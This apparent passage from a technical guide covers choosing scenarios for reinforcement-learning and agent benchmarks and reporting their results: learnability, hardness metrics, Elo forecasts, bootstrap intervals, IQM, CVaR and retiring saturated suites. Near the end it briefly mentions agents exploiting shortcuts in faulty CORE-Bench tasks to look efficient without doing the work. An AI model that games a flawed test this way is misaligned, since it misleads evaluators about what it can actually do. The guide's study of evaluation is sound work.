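Here p is the agent's current success rate in the scenario. The first factor is the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and the second is how much it could still improve. Like the information in a pass-or-fail episode, learnability is highest at a success rate of 50% and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. In a typical setup, the method tests the agent on 5,000 random scenarios and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random scenarios, and repeats the selection as the agent improves.

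Many earlier methods looked for scenarios with high regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's return. An impossible scenario has no regret, because even the best agent would fail. But the best possible return is usually unknown, so these methods estimated regret, partly from the agent's predictions of its future reward.

Rutherford and colleagues checked two common estimates on 2,500 robot navigation scenarios, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One estimate was unrelated to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The other was weakly related to learnability but noisy, and often gave high values to scenarios the agent had already mastered. Agents trained with these estimates therefore spend much of their time on scenarios they can already solve.

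True regret worked much better. When the researchers used only solvable scenarios and ranked them by failure rate, which closely follows true regret, agents did about as well as they did with learnability. The same ranking did badly when impossible scenarios were included, because it placed those scenarios near the top.

Learnability beat the established methods in all four of the study's test domains. Gilewicz and colleagues tried a simplified version on walking robots, with mixed results. Replacing a regret estimate with learnability raised success on Barkour's structured terrains from 37.0% to 45.2% but made almost no difference on Go1's random terrains. In another curriculum, the same replacement lowered W01-TEK's success at quarter difficulty from 91.2% to 83.8%.

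Learnability has two weaknesses as a rule for choosing test scenarios. A scenario's learnability changes as agents improve, so a suite chosen for one agent soon becomes too easy for the next. Learnability also doesn't separate skill from luck. A scenario decided by a coin toss always has a 50% success rate, and so the highest possible learnability, although there is nothing to learn. Rutherford and colleagues apply the method only to deterministic tasks with a pass-or-fail result.

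### Formal measures of hardness

Success rates depend on which agents someone has tested, but theorists have tried to calculate hardness from the environment itself. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) reviewed these measures in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* and tested some with Pharos, their library of adjustable environments.

The best-understood measures of difficulty are for tabular learning, in which the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. One is the diameter, the expected number of steps the best policy needs to travel between the two states hardest to connect. A long maze has a larger diameter than a short one and takes more exploring.

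Another measure uses suboptimality gaps:

gap = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V*(s) is the expected return from state s under perfect play, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then plays perfectly. The gap between them is the expected return the agent loses by choosing a. Small gaps make learning harder, because the agent needs many attempts to notice that one action is slightly worse. The measure adds up the reciprocals of the gaps, so a gap of 0.01 contributes 100 and a gap of 0.5 contributes 2.

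Neural networks don't learn about each state separately. An agent that has learned to avoid cars in one lane of Freeway can use that knowledge in the other lanes, so measures based on the number of states or the connections between them can greatly overstate the difficulty. Some measures allow for this transfer, but they are impractical. The eluder dimension, for instance, is roughly the length of the longest series of examples in which none can be predicted from the ones before it. It can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network, so by this measure all the commonly used environments would be infinitely hard.

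Conserva and colleagues found that the tabular measures alone did not predict well how deep reinforcement learning agents performed. The form of the observations often mattered more. The same maze can be easy for an agent that receives its coordinates and hard for one that receives a picture. Tomilin and colleagues found similar evidence in CRAX. When they replaced sensor readings with camera images, none of the four methods they tried learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks.

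A scenario's hardness also doesn't reliably indicate which ability it requires, since an open-loop policy can solve even a deterministic maze with a very large diameter.

### Launching near zero

Language-model benchmark designers are often advised to make launch scores as low as possible. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend that the best current models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and consider a benchmark dead if the top model already scores 80%. They also report a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, to aim for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* proposes tasks well beyond human experts, such as unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. However, such tasks have no reference solution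 to show that they are possible.

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 argues against minimising launch scores, partly because designers often do it by discarding whatever a current model gets right. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time in each of 1,000 scenarios, and the designer keeps only the 300 in which it failed its single attempt. The launch score is 0%, but another agent of the same ability would score about 70%. shash42 concedes that agents tend to fail on the same items, so the real jump would be smaller. Running the first agent again on the selected scenarios would show how much of the apparent difficulty was bad luck.

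shash42 recommends trying hard to raise the score on a benchmark before releasing it, because this often exposes shortcuts. At least half of the questions in MMMU Pro, a test of image understanding, turned out to be answerable without the images, which a low score at launch would not have revealed.

Near-zero scores are a further problem for reinforcement learning agents that start from scratch, because an agent that never succeeds may never receive a reward to learn from. This happened to PPO in the version of Kangaroo without enemies. A suite for such agents needs easy scenarios as well as hard ones.

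### How hard the next robot benchmark should be

Yang and colleagues used their Elo scale to estimate how hard a new robot benchmark must be to last. If new benchmarks keep getting harder at the past rate, the next one would appear around July 2027, with most of its tasks between 2240 and 3070 points. The best policy would already score about 56% on the median task and saturate the benchmark in about eight months.

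RoboDojo is expected to saturate in September 2027. A benchmark released then would need tasks rated from about 2758 to 3480 Elo points to last a year. The lower figure is roughly the best policy's expected rating at release, and the upper figure is its expected rating a year later. By the Elo formula, the best policy would initially succeed at about 50% of attempts on the easiest tasks, 11% on tasks in the middle of the range and 1.5% on the hardest.

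Most other policies would score close to zero. π0.5, which ranks 15th of the 44 policies in the survey, would succeed about 0.3% of the time even at the easy end. A benchmark built to challenge the leading policy for a year would have a floor effect for many of the policies researchers use today, unless it also included easier tasks.

The estimate assumes that the best policy keeps gaining about 730 points a year, as it has since June 2026. Before that, it gained about 70 a year, and at that pace it would take ten years to get from 2758 to 3480.

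Two known ways to reach this range are open-ended tasks and randomised scenes. RoboDojo's eight open-ended tasks have a median difficulty of 2782, and five are hard enough for the new benchmark. Randomising the scene made the task harder in all 69 cases where Yang and colleagues could compare the task with and without it. The median increase was 424 points on RoboTwin 2.0, enough to lower a 50% success rate to 8%, but only 77 points on SimplerEnv. Randomisation can also stop agents from relying on a memorised plan, as with SMACv2's random battles.

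### A procedure for choosing scenarios

A designer can start by piloting more scenarios than the benchmark needs. The pilot should include a weak agent, the strongest available agent and an agent built without the ability being tested. For a test of perception, this last agent could be an open-loop policy, and for a test of memory, a policy that sees only the current observation. The table shows how a designer might act on invented results from a test of perception.

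| Scenario | Open-loop policy | Weak agent | Strong agent | Reference solution | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 95% | 98% | 100% | Remove, since it hardly requires perception |
| B | 4% | 97% | 99% | 100% | Keep a few like this to check that new code works |
| C | 3% | 35% | 70% | 100% | Keep, since it separates current agents |
| D | 0% | 1% | 8% | 100% | Keep for later agents |
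| E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Repair or remove, since it may be impossible |

Each learning method needs several training runs in the pilot. In CRAX's lowest tier, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed only slowly after that.

The reference solution shows whether a scenario is solvable. In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, Bercovich advises designers of tasks for coding agents to run that solution themselves and to read the records of failed attempts, which can show whether agents fail because the task is hard or because its instructions or tests are faulty. In a game or a robot simulation, a planning program or a skilled person can provide the solution. The solution should use only the observations that agents will receive, since a planner that knows the whole map may succeed where no agent with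 a limited view could.

The remaining scenarios should range in difficulty from the weakest agents worth comparing to the best agent expected by the end of the benchmark's life. If difficulty levels are 200 Elo points apart, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time at one level succeeds 76% of the time at the next easier level and 24% at the next harder one. At the recent rate of progress in robot manipulation, the best policy would gain 200 points in a little over three months. At the earlier rate, it would take almost three years.

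The designer should also decide before release when to replace scenarios. They could start building new ones when results meet Yang and colleagues' criterion, an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. Going from 50% to 90% on a given task requires a gain of about 380 Elo points, which takes six months at the recent pace and more than five years at the earlier one. The designer could stop counting a scenario towards the ranking at a second threshold, such as 95%. Publishing both thresholds in advance makes it harder to drop a scenario just because a favoured method fails there. When new scenarios replace old ones, running several of the same policies on both sets keeps the scores comparable.

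## How to report difficulty, remaining headroom and worst cases

Even when the scenarios are well chosen, publishing only the average score can mislead readers. They also need to know how each method did at each level of difficulty and on its worst scenarios, what a very simple policy would have scored, and what the highest possible score was.

### Scores by difficulty

Gilewicz and colleagues' tests of walking robots show how much an average can leave out. The table gives success rates for the robot Barkour after four kinds of training. As before, d is the terrain difficulty, from 0 to 1.

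| Training terrains | Flat ground | Random, d = 0.25 | Random, d = 0.5 | Structured terrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 90.9% | 20.9% | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Easy only | 92.9% | 59.5% | 20.9% | 28.3% |
| Harder after each success | 92.6% | 60.1% | 29.2% | 42.8% |
| Chosen for learnability | 92.7% | 31.1% | 15.5% | 45.2% |

On flat ground, the four methods score within two points of each other. The turning commands limit the best attainable score there to about 95%, so the headroom is about two points, not the seven there would be if 100% were attainable. At quarter difficulty, training on easy terrains looks as good as gradually raising the difficulty. It falls 8 points behind at half difficulty and more than 14 points behind on structured terrains such as stairs and trenches. Gilewicz and colleagues point out that on three of their five robots, the best method on random terrains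 was not the best on structured ones.

### Baselines and the best attainable score

A results table should include a row for random actions, one for an open-loop policy and one for a simple method that is easy to run. With these rows and an estimate of the best attainable score, a reader can work out how much of the possible improvement a method has achieved:

share achieved = (score − baseline score) ÷ (best attainable score − baseline score)

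If an open-loop policy scores 70% and the best attainable score is 90%, a method that scores 80% has achieved half of the possible improvement.

The choice of baseline for normalizing scores affects the result. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* with Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Researchers often divide each game's score by the PPO algorithm's score, but a few games then produce very large ratios that dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rescaling by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

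When nobody knows the best attainable score, combining the successes of many agents gives a lower bound. CORE-Bench tests whether language-model agents can reproduce a published study's results by running its code. Its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has an "any agent" row for this purpose. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 on a corrected version with 39 tasks, using three different scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. No scaffold solved more than 90% of the tasks, but together the three solved all 39. All the tasks are therefore solvable, although a single agent might not be able to solve them all reliably.

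### Confidence intervals

Six of the 20 agents in that study solved at least 38 of the 39 tasks. With 38 successes, the 95% confidence interval for an agent's success rate runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, so the benchmark is too small to show whether such an agent fails once in ten tasks or once in 200.

That interval covers only chance variation in the test. A learning method's results also vary between training runs, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap to account for this. If a method has ten training runs per scenario, a program draws ten of those results at random for each scenario, with repeats allowed, and calculates the score for the whole suite. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

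Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games to see how many training runs researchers need. Studies of this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs and compared median scores across games. With medians, researchers needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. Bootstrap intervals were accurate with as few as ten runs but too narrow with three.

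Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were more pessimistic. They tested eight algorithms on 14 simple environments and found that bootstrap intervals for the mean could need about 100 runs per environment to be reliable. Their standard was stricter, since the intervals for all eight algorithms had to be correct at once. They also used the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme results than the measures Agarwal and colleagues tested. Even with 100 runs, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Researchers with only five runs should therefore expect to detect only large differences.

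### Summarising a whole suite

Agarwal and colleagues propose several alternatives to the mean and median, including the interquartile mean (IQM). It pools the results of all training runs on all scenarios, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme scores can't dominate the IQM, and it requires fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

A performance profile is a curve that shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold:

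F(τ) = number of runs with a score above τ ÷ total number of runs

When one method's curve is above another's everywhere, that method is better by any reasonable summary, but the curves often cross. On Atari, the algorithm IQN had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above any threshold higher than twice the human score, but Rainbow did better at lower thresholds.

The optimality gap measures how far a method falls short of a target γ on average:

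optimality gap = mean of max(γ − score, 0)

The optimality gap treats a score above the target the same as a score exactly on it, so a surplus in an easy game can't make up for a failure in a hard one. If the target is 1, which is the human reference score on Atari, an agent that scores 10 in one game and 0 in another has a mean of 5 and an optimality gap of 0.5. An agent that scores 0.9 in both has a lower mean, 0.9, but also a smaller gap, 0.1.

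Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues compared had human-normalized scores above 50 in the game James Bond. In a suite of 55 games, that score alone adds more than 0.9 to an algorithm's mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level would. The algorithms also ranked differently by optimality gap than by median or IQM. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recent algorithms had improved on average but seemed to have got worse at the games where agents were still below human level.

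The optimality gap can also have a ceiling effect. Agent57's average score beats the human reference in all 57 games, so its gap on those averages is zero, and a better agent's gap would also be zero. Researchers then need a higher target, such as the world record.

The earlier example shows how these measures differ. A scores 100% in nine scenarios and 40% in the tenth, while B scores 94% in all ten. Here A and B are learning methods, and every training run of the same method gives the same result.

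| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 94% | 94% |
| Interquartile mean | 100% | 94% |
| Share of runs above 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of runs above 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Optimality gap, target 90% | 5 points | 0 points |
| Mean of the worst tenth of scenarios | 40% | 94% |

Method A has the higher IQM because the IQM discards all the results from the tenth scenario. The IQM measures typical performance well, but it can completely hide a failure that affects less than a quarter of the runs. For this reason, Jordan and colleagues prefer the mean when the goal is an algorithm that works reliably on every problem. The mean includes the failures, although high scores elsewhere can offset them.

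Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen scenario. UCB-DrAC's developers had reported an improvement over the earlier method PLR on Procgen, but the probability that UCB-DrAC beat PLR was only 40% to 50%. This measure ignores the size of the difference, so a method that is 1% better everywhere gets the same value as one that is twice as good everywhere.

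### CVaR step by step

Rutherford and colleagues used CVaR, the mean success rate on an agent's worst scenarios, to test a simulated robot that has to cross a cluttered area, 11 metres square, using laser distance readings. For each trained agent, they followed four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random scenarios in which the goal can be reached.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes in each.
3. Select the share of scenarios with the lowest success rates. For the worst 1%, that is 100 scenarios.
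4. Run the agent in those scenarios again, and report its average success rate in the new episodes.

They repeated this for different shares of the scenarios, from a small fraction to all 10,000, and averaged the results over ten training runs of each method.

Across all the scenarios, the training methods performed similarly, and each solved the vast majority. But agents trained on scenarios chosen for their learnability did clearly better in the worst scenarios. Similarly, on the maze benchmark Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on a set of hand-designed mazes, but the learnability method was significantly better on the worst random mazes.

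CVaR can't separate methods if the suite contains nothing difficult. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid, the methods performed very similarly even in their worst mazes. Halving the maximum density of obstacles for the navigation robot did not have this effect, because steering that robot is difficult even in fairly open space.

CVaR also scores each agent on its own worst scenarios, so two agents' scores don't cover the same situations. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared methods scenario by scenario. For example, they counted the scenarios that one method nearly always solved and the other rarely did.

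CVaR doesn't always change the conclusion. In Gilewicz and colleagues' tests at quarter difficulty, for four of the five robots, the best methods on the hardest quarter of terrains were also among the best on average, so the leading methods had not raised their averages by neglecting the hardest terrains.

### Why the worst scenarios need fresh episodes

Using the same episodes to pick an agent's worst scenarios and to score it on them makes the agent look worse than it is, because some scenarios are in the worst group only through bad luck.

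Gilewicz and colleagues showed this by simulating 2,000 terrains, with a true success rate of 0.5 on every terrain. With four episodes per terrain, the measured success rate on the worst quarter of terrains averaged 0.19 instead of 0.5.

A short calculation gives the same result. With a 50% chance of success in each of four episodes, 6.25% of terrains have no successes and 25% have exactly one. The worst quarter therefore consists of all the terrains with no successes, plus enough terrains with one success to make up the other 18.75%. Its average success rate is

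(6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25) ÷ 25 = 0.1875

More episodes reduce the error but don't remove it. With the ten episodes that Rutherford and colleagues used, the figure would be about 0.30.

Fresh episodes solve this problem because bad luck in one set of episodes doesn't carry over to another. Gilewicz and colleagues ran two sets of four episodes on every terrain. They used the first set to find the worst quarter of terrains and the second to score them, then swapped the sets and averaged the results. This method, called cross-fitting, gave 0.49 in the simulation.

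Scoring on fresh episodes can overestimate worst-case performance, however, if the first set fails to identify the hardest scenarios. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on a quarter of the terrains and 90% on the rest, so the true CVaR for the worst quarter is 60%. With four episodes per terrain, the group selected as the worst quarter would include many easier terrains, and fresh episodes would give about 72%. Scoring on the original episodes would give about 53%. Both estimates get closer to 60% with more episodes per terrain, so a report should state the number of episodes used for selection and for scoring.

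This may explain an odd result for the robot W01-TEK. After random training, it succeeded on 84.5% of all quarter-difficulty terrains and on 84.6% of the supposedly hardest quarter of them. Either those terrains hardly differ in difficulty, or four episodes were too few to identify the hard ones.

### A standard protocol

Because the papers in their survey of cooperative games differed so much in how they tested algorithms, Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol:

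1. Use every scenario in a fixed set chosen by the benchmark's designers. Include the best published competitor, and tune all methods with the same computing budget.
2. Train each method ten times. Use 2 million time steps for algorithms that can reuse old experience, such as QMIX, and 20 million for those that learn only from their current policy's experience, such as MAPPO.
3. Every 10,000 steps, test the current policy for 32 episodes.
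4. After training, test the best policy found along the way for 320 new episodes.
5. Rescale the returns in each scenario so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then calculate the IQM, optimality gap, performance profiles and probability of improvement, with bootstrap intervals for the IQM and optimality gap.
6. Publish the results for each scenario with confidence intervals, along with all the settings, the code and the raw data.

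The new episodes in step 4 correct for good luck, just as the fresh episodes in CVaR correct for bad luck. In 2 million steps, the protocol tests 200 versions of the policy. Even if every version wins only 90% of the time, at least one will almost certainly win all 32 of its test episodes, and reporting that result would overstate its win rate as 100%.

The rescaling in step 5 can hide a ceiling effect. If every method's return on a map is between 19.8 and 20, the worst method gets a rescaled score of 0 and the best gets 1, even though their returns are almost equal. The rescaled scores also change when someone adds a method to the comparison. The results for each scenario should therefore include the original win rates, which Gorsane and colleagues also want researchers to record.

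The protocol doesn't require an open-loop baseline, an estimate of the best attainable score or a measure of the worst cases. Researchers would have to add these to find out whether a map requires observation and how much headroom is left.

### The same results reported badly and well

Suppose a team tests a new method for delivery robots in ten scenarios and reports an average success rate of 85.7%, compared with 83.4% for the previous best method. A reader would conclude that the new method is slightly better and that there are about 14 points of headroom.

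A full table of the same invented results leads to different conclusions. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals from ten training runs.

| Scenarios | Random actions | Open-loop policy | Old method | New method | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (5) | 20% | 95% | 98% (97–99) | 100% (99–100) | 100% |
| Medium (3) | 0% | 10% | 88% (86–90) | 99% (98–100) | 100% |
| Hard (2) | 0% | 0% | 40% (36–44) | 30% (25–35) | 70% |
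| Average of all ten | 10% | 50.5% | 83.4% | 85.7% | 94% |

The easy scenarios hardly test whether a robot can respond to its surroundings, because an open-loop policy succeeds 95% of the time. The new method's real advantage is in the medium scenarios, which it nearly solves. It does worse than the old method in the hard scenarios.

In 30% of the hard episodes, a locked door blocks the only route, so no robot can score above 70% on the hard scenarios. This reduces the headroom on the whole suite to 8.3 points, 8 of which come from the two hard scenarios. Someone improving the new method would know to work on these scenarios, and a customer whose buildings resemble them should keep the old method.

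Replacing the average with a more robust statistic, such as the interquartile mean (IQM), would make the short report worse. If training runs vary little, the IQM leaves out the hard scenarios altogether and is about 99.5% for the new method and 93% for the old one.

### Whether to retire saturated benchmarks

When the best agents all score near the maximum, researchers often replace the benchmark with a harder one. The dispute over this practice is partly about what benchmarks are for.

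Castro defends the Atari suite because the research was meant to show how and why a method works, and whether it is likely to work elsewhere, rather than to play Atari well. Researchers can use the games for this without setting a new record score. For example, Castro shows that DQN's scores can depend heavily on whether an episode ends when the player loses a life. Two popular software packages do this by default and two others don't, so results from different packages may not be comparable.

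Castro recommends analyzing results game by game, asking where a method helps, whether those games have something in common, and whether the result holds when the settings change. This also makes saturation easier to handle, since researchers can set aside the games at their ceiling and still learn from the others. Modified versions such as HackAtari make the old games more informative again.

Jordan and colleagues criticise benchmarking whether or not the benchmark is saturated. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers from a major 2022 conference, 91% of those with experiments compared performance, while about 35% included controlled experiments to understand how an algorithm works. A benchmark score can show that an algorithm did well but not why, even if the benchmark is harder. They recommend more controlled experiments, which can often answer a useful question with far less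 computing power. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), which discusses the walking task Hopper, similarly calls for more work on what benchmarks represent.

The CORE-Bench study tested what researchers can still learn after accuracy has saturated. Its agents are language models, not reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch, but many of the same measurements would be possible in a game or a robot simulation. Nadgir and colleagues found large differences between agents with similar accuracy:

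- GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both solved 97.4% of the tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
- Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.
- In repeated runs, five agents succeeded 93% of the time on average but put their confidence at only 32%. Their stated confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

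High scores also helped expose faults in the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems.

Some of this evidence doesn't show that the old benchmark was still useful. Nadgir and colleagues ran a separate experiment, on 20 other papers, to test whether agents help people. People working alone took about twice as long as people working with an agent. The five participants were also co-authors.

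Reliability can saturate along with accuracy. If an agent succeeds 93% of the time on every task, two runs of the same task will agree 87% of the time. At a 99% success rate, they will agree 98% of the time, so it is unsurprising that the most accurate agent in the study was also the most consistent.

Replacing a benchmark is most justified when people use it to rank the best agents, because telling them apart near the ceiling can take thousands of episodes. An old benchmark can also mislead people who don't follow the research closely. In slides about Akhtar and colleagues' survey, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) warns that official lists of benchmarks often can't keep up as tests saturate. It considers saturation most harmful when a benchmark has known flaws, because high scores then make people falsely confident that a question about AI's abilities has been settled.

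A replacement benchmark doesn't need a fixed maximum score. Epoch AI recommends optimisation problems, in which an agent can keep improving on the best human solution, so reaching human level doesn't saturate the benchmark.

These arguments support retiring a saturated suite from rankings of the best agents while keeping it for experiments that don't depend on the top score. But the suite must still test what it is supposed to test. A StarCraft map that an open-loop policy can win doesn't test teamwork, even if we measure how efficiently or consistently other agents win it. Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed CORE-Bench's faulty tasks before comparing costs, since an agent that finds a shortcut can look efficient without doing the work. They published the result as version 1.1, in which ten of the 39 tasks are new, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original's.
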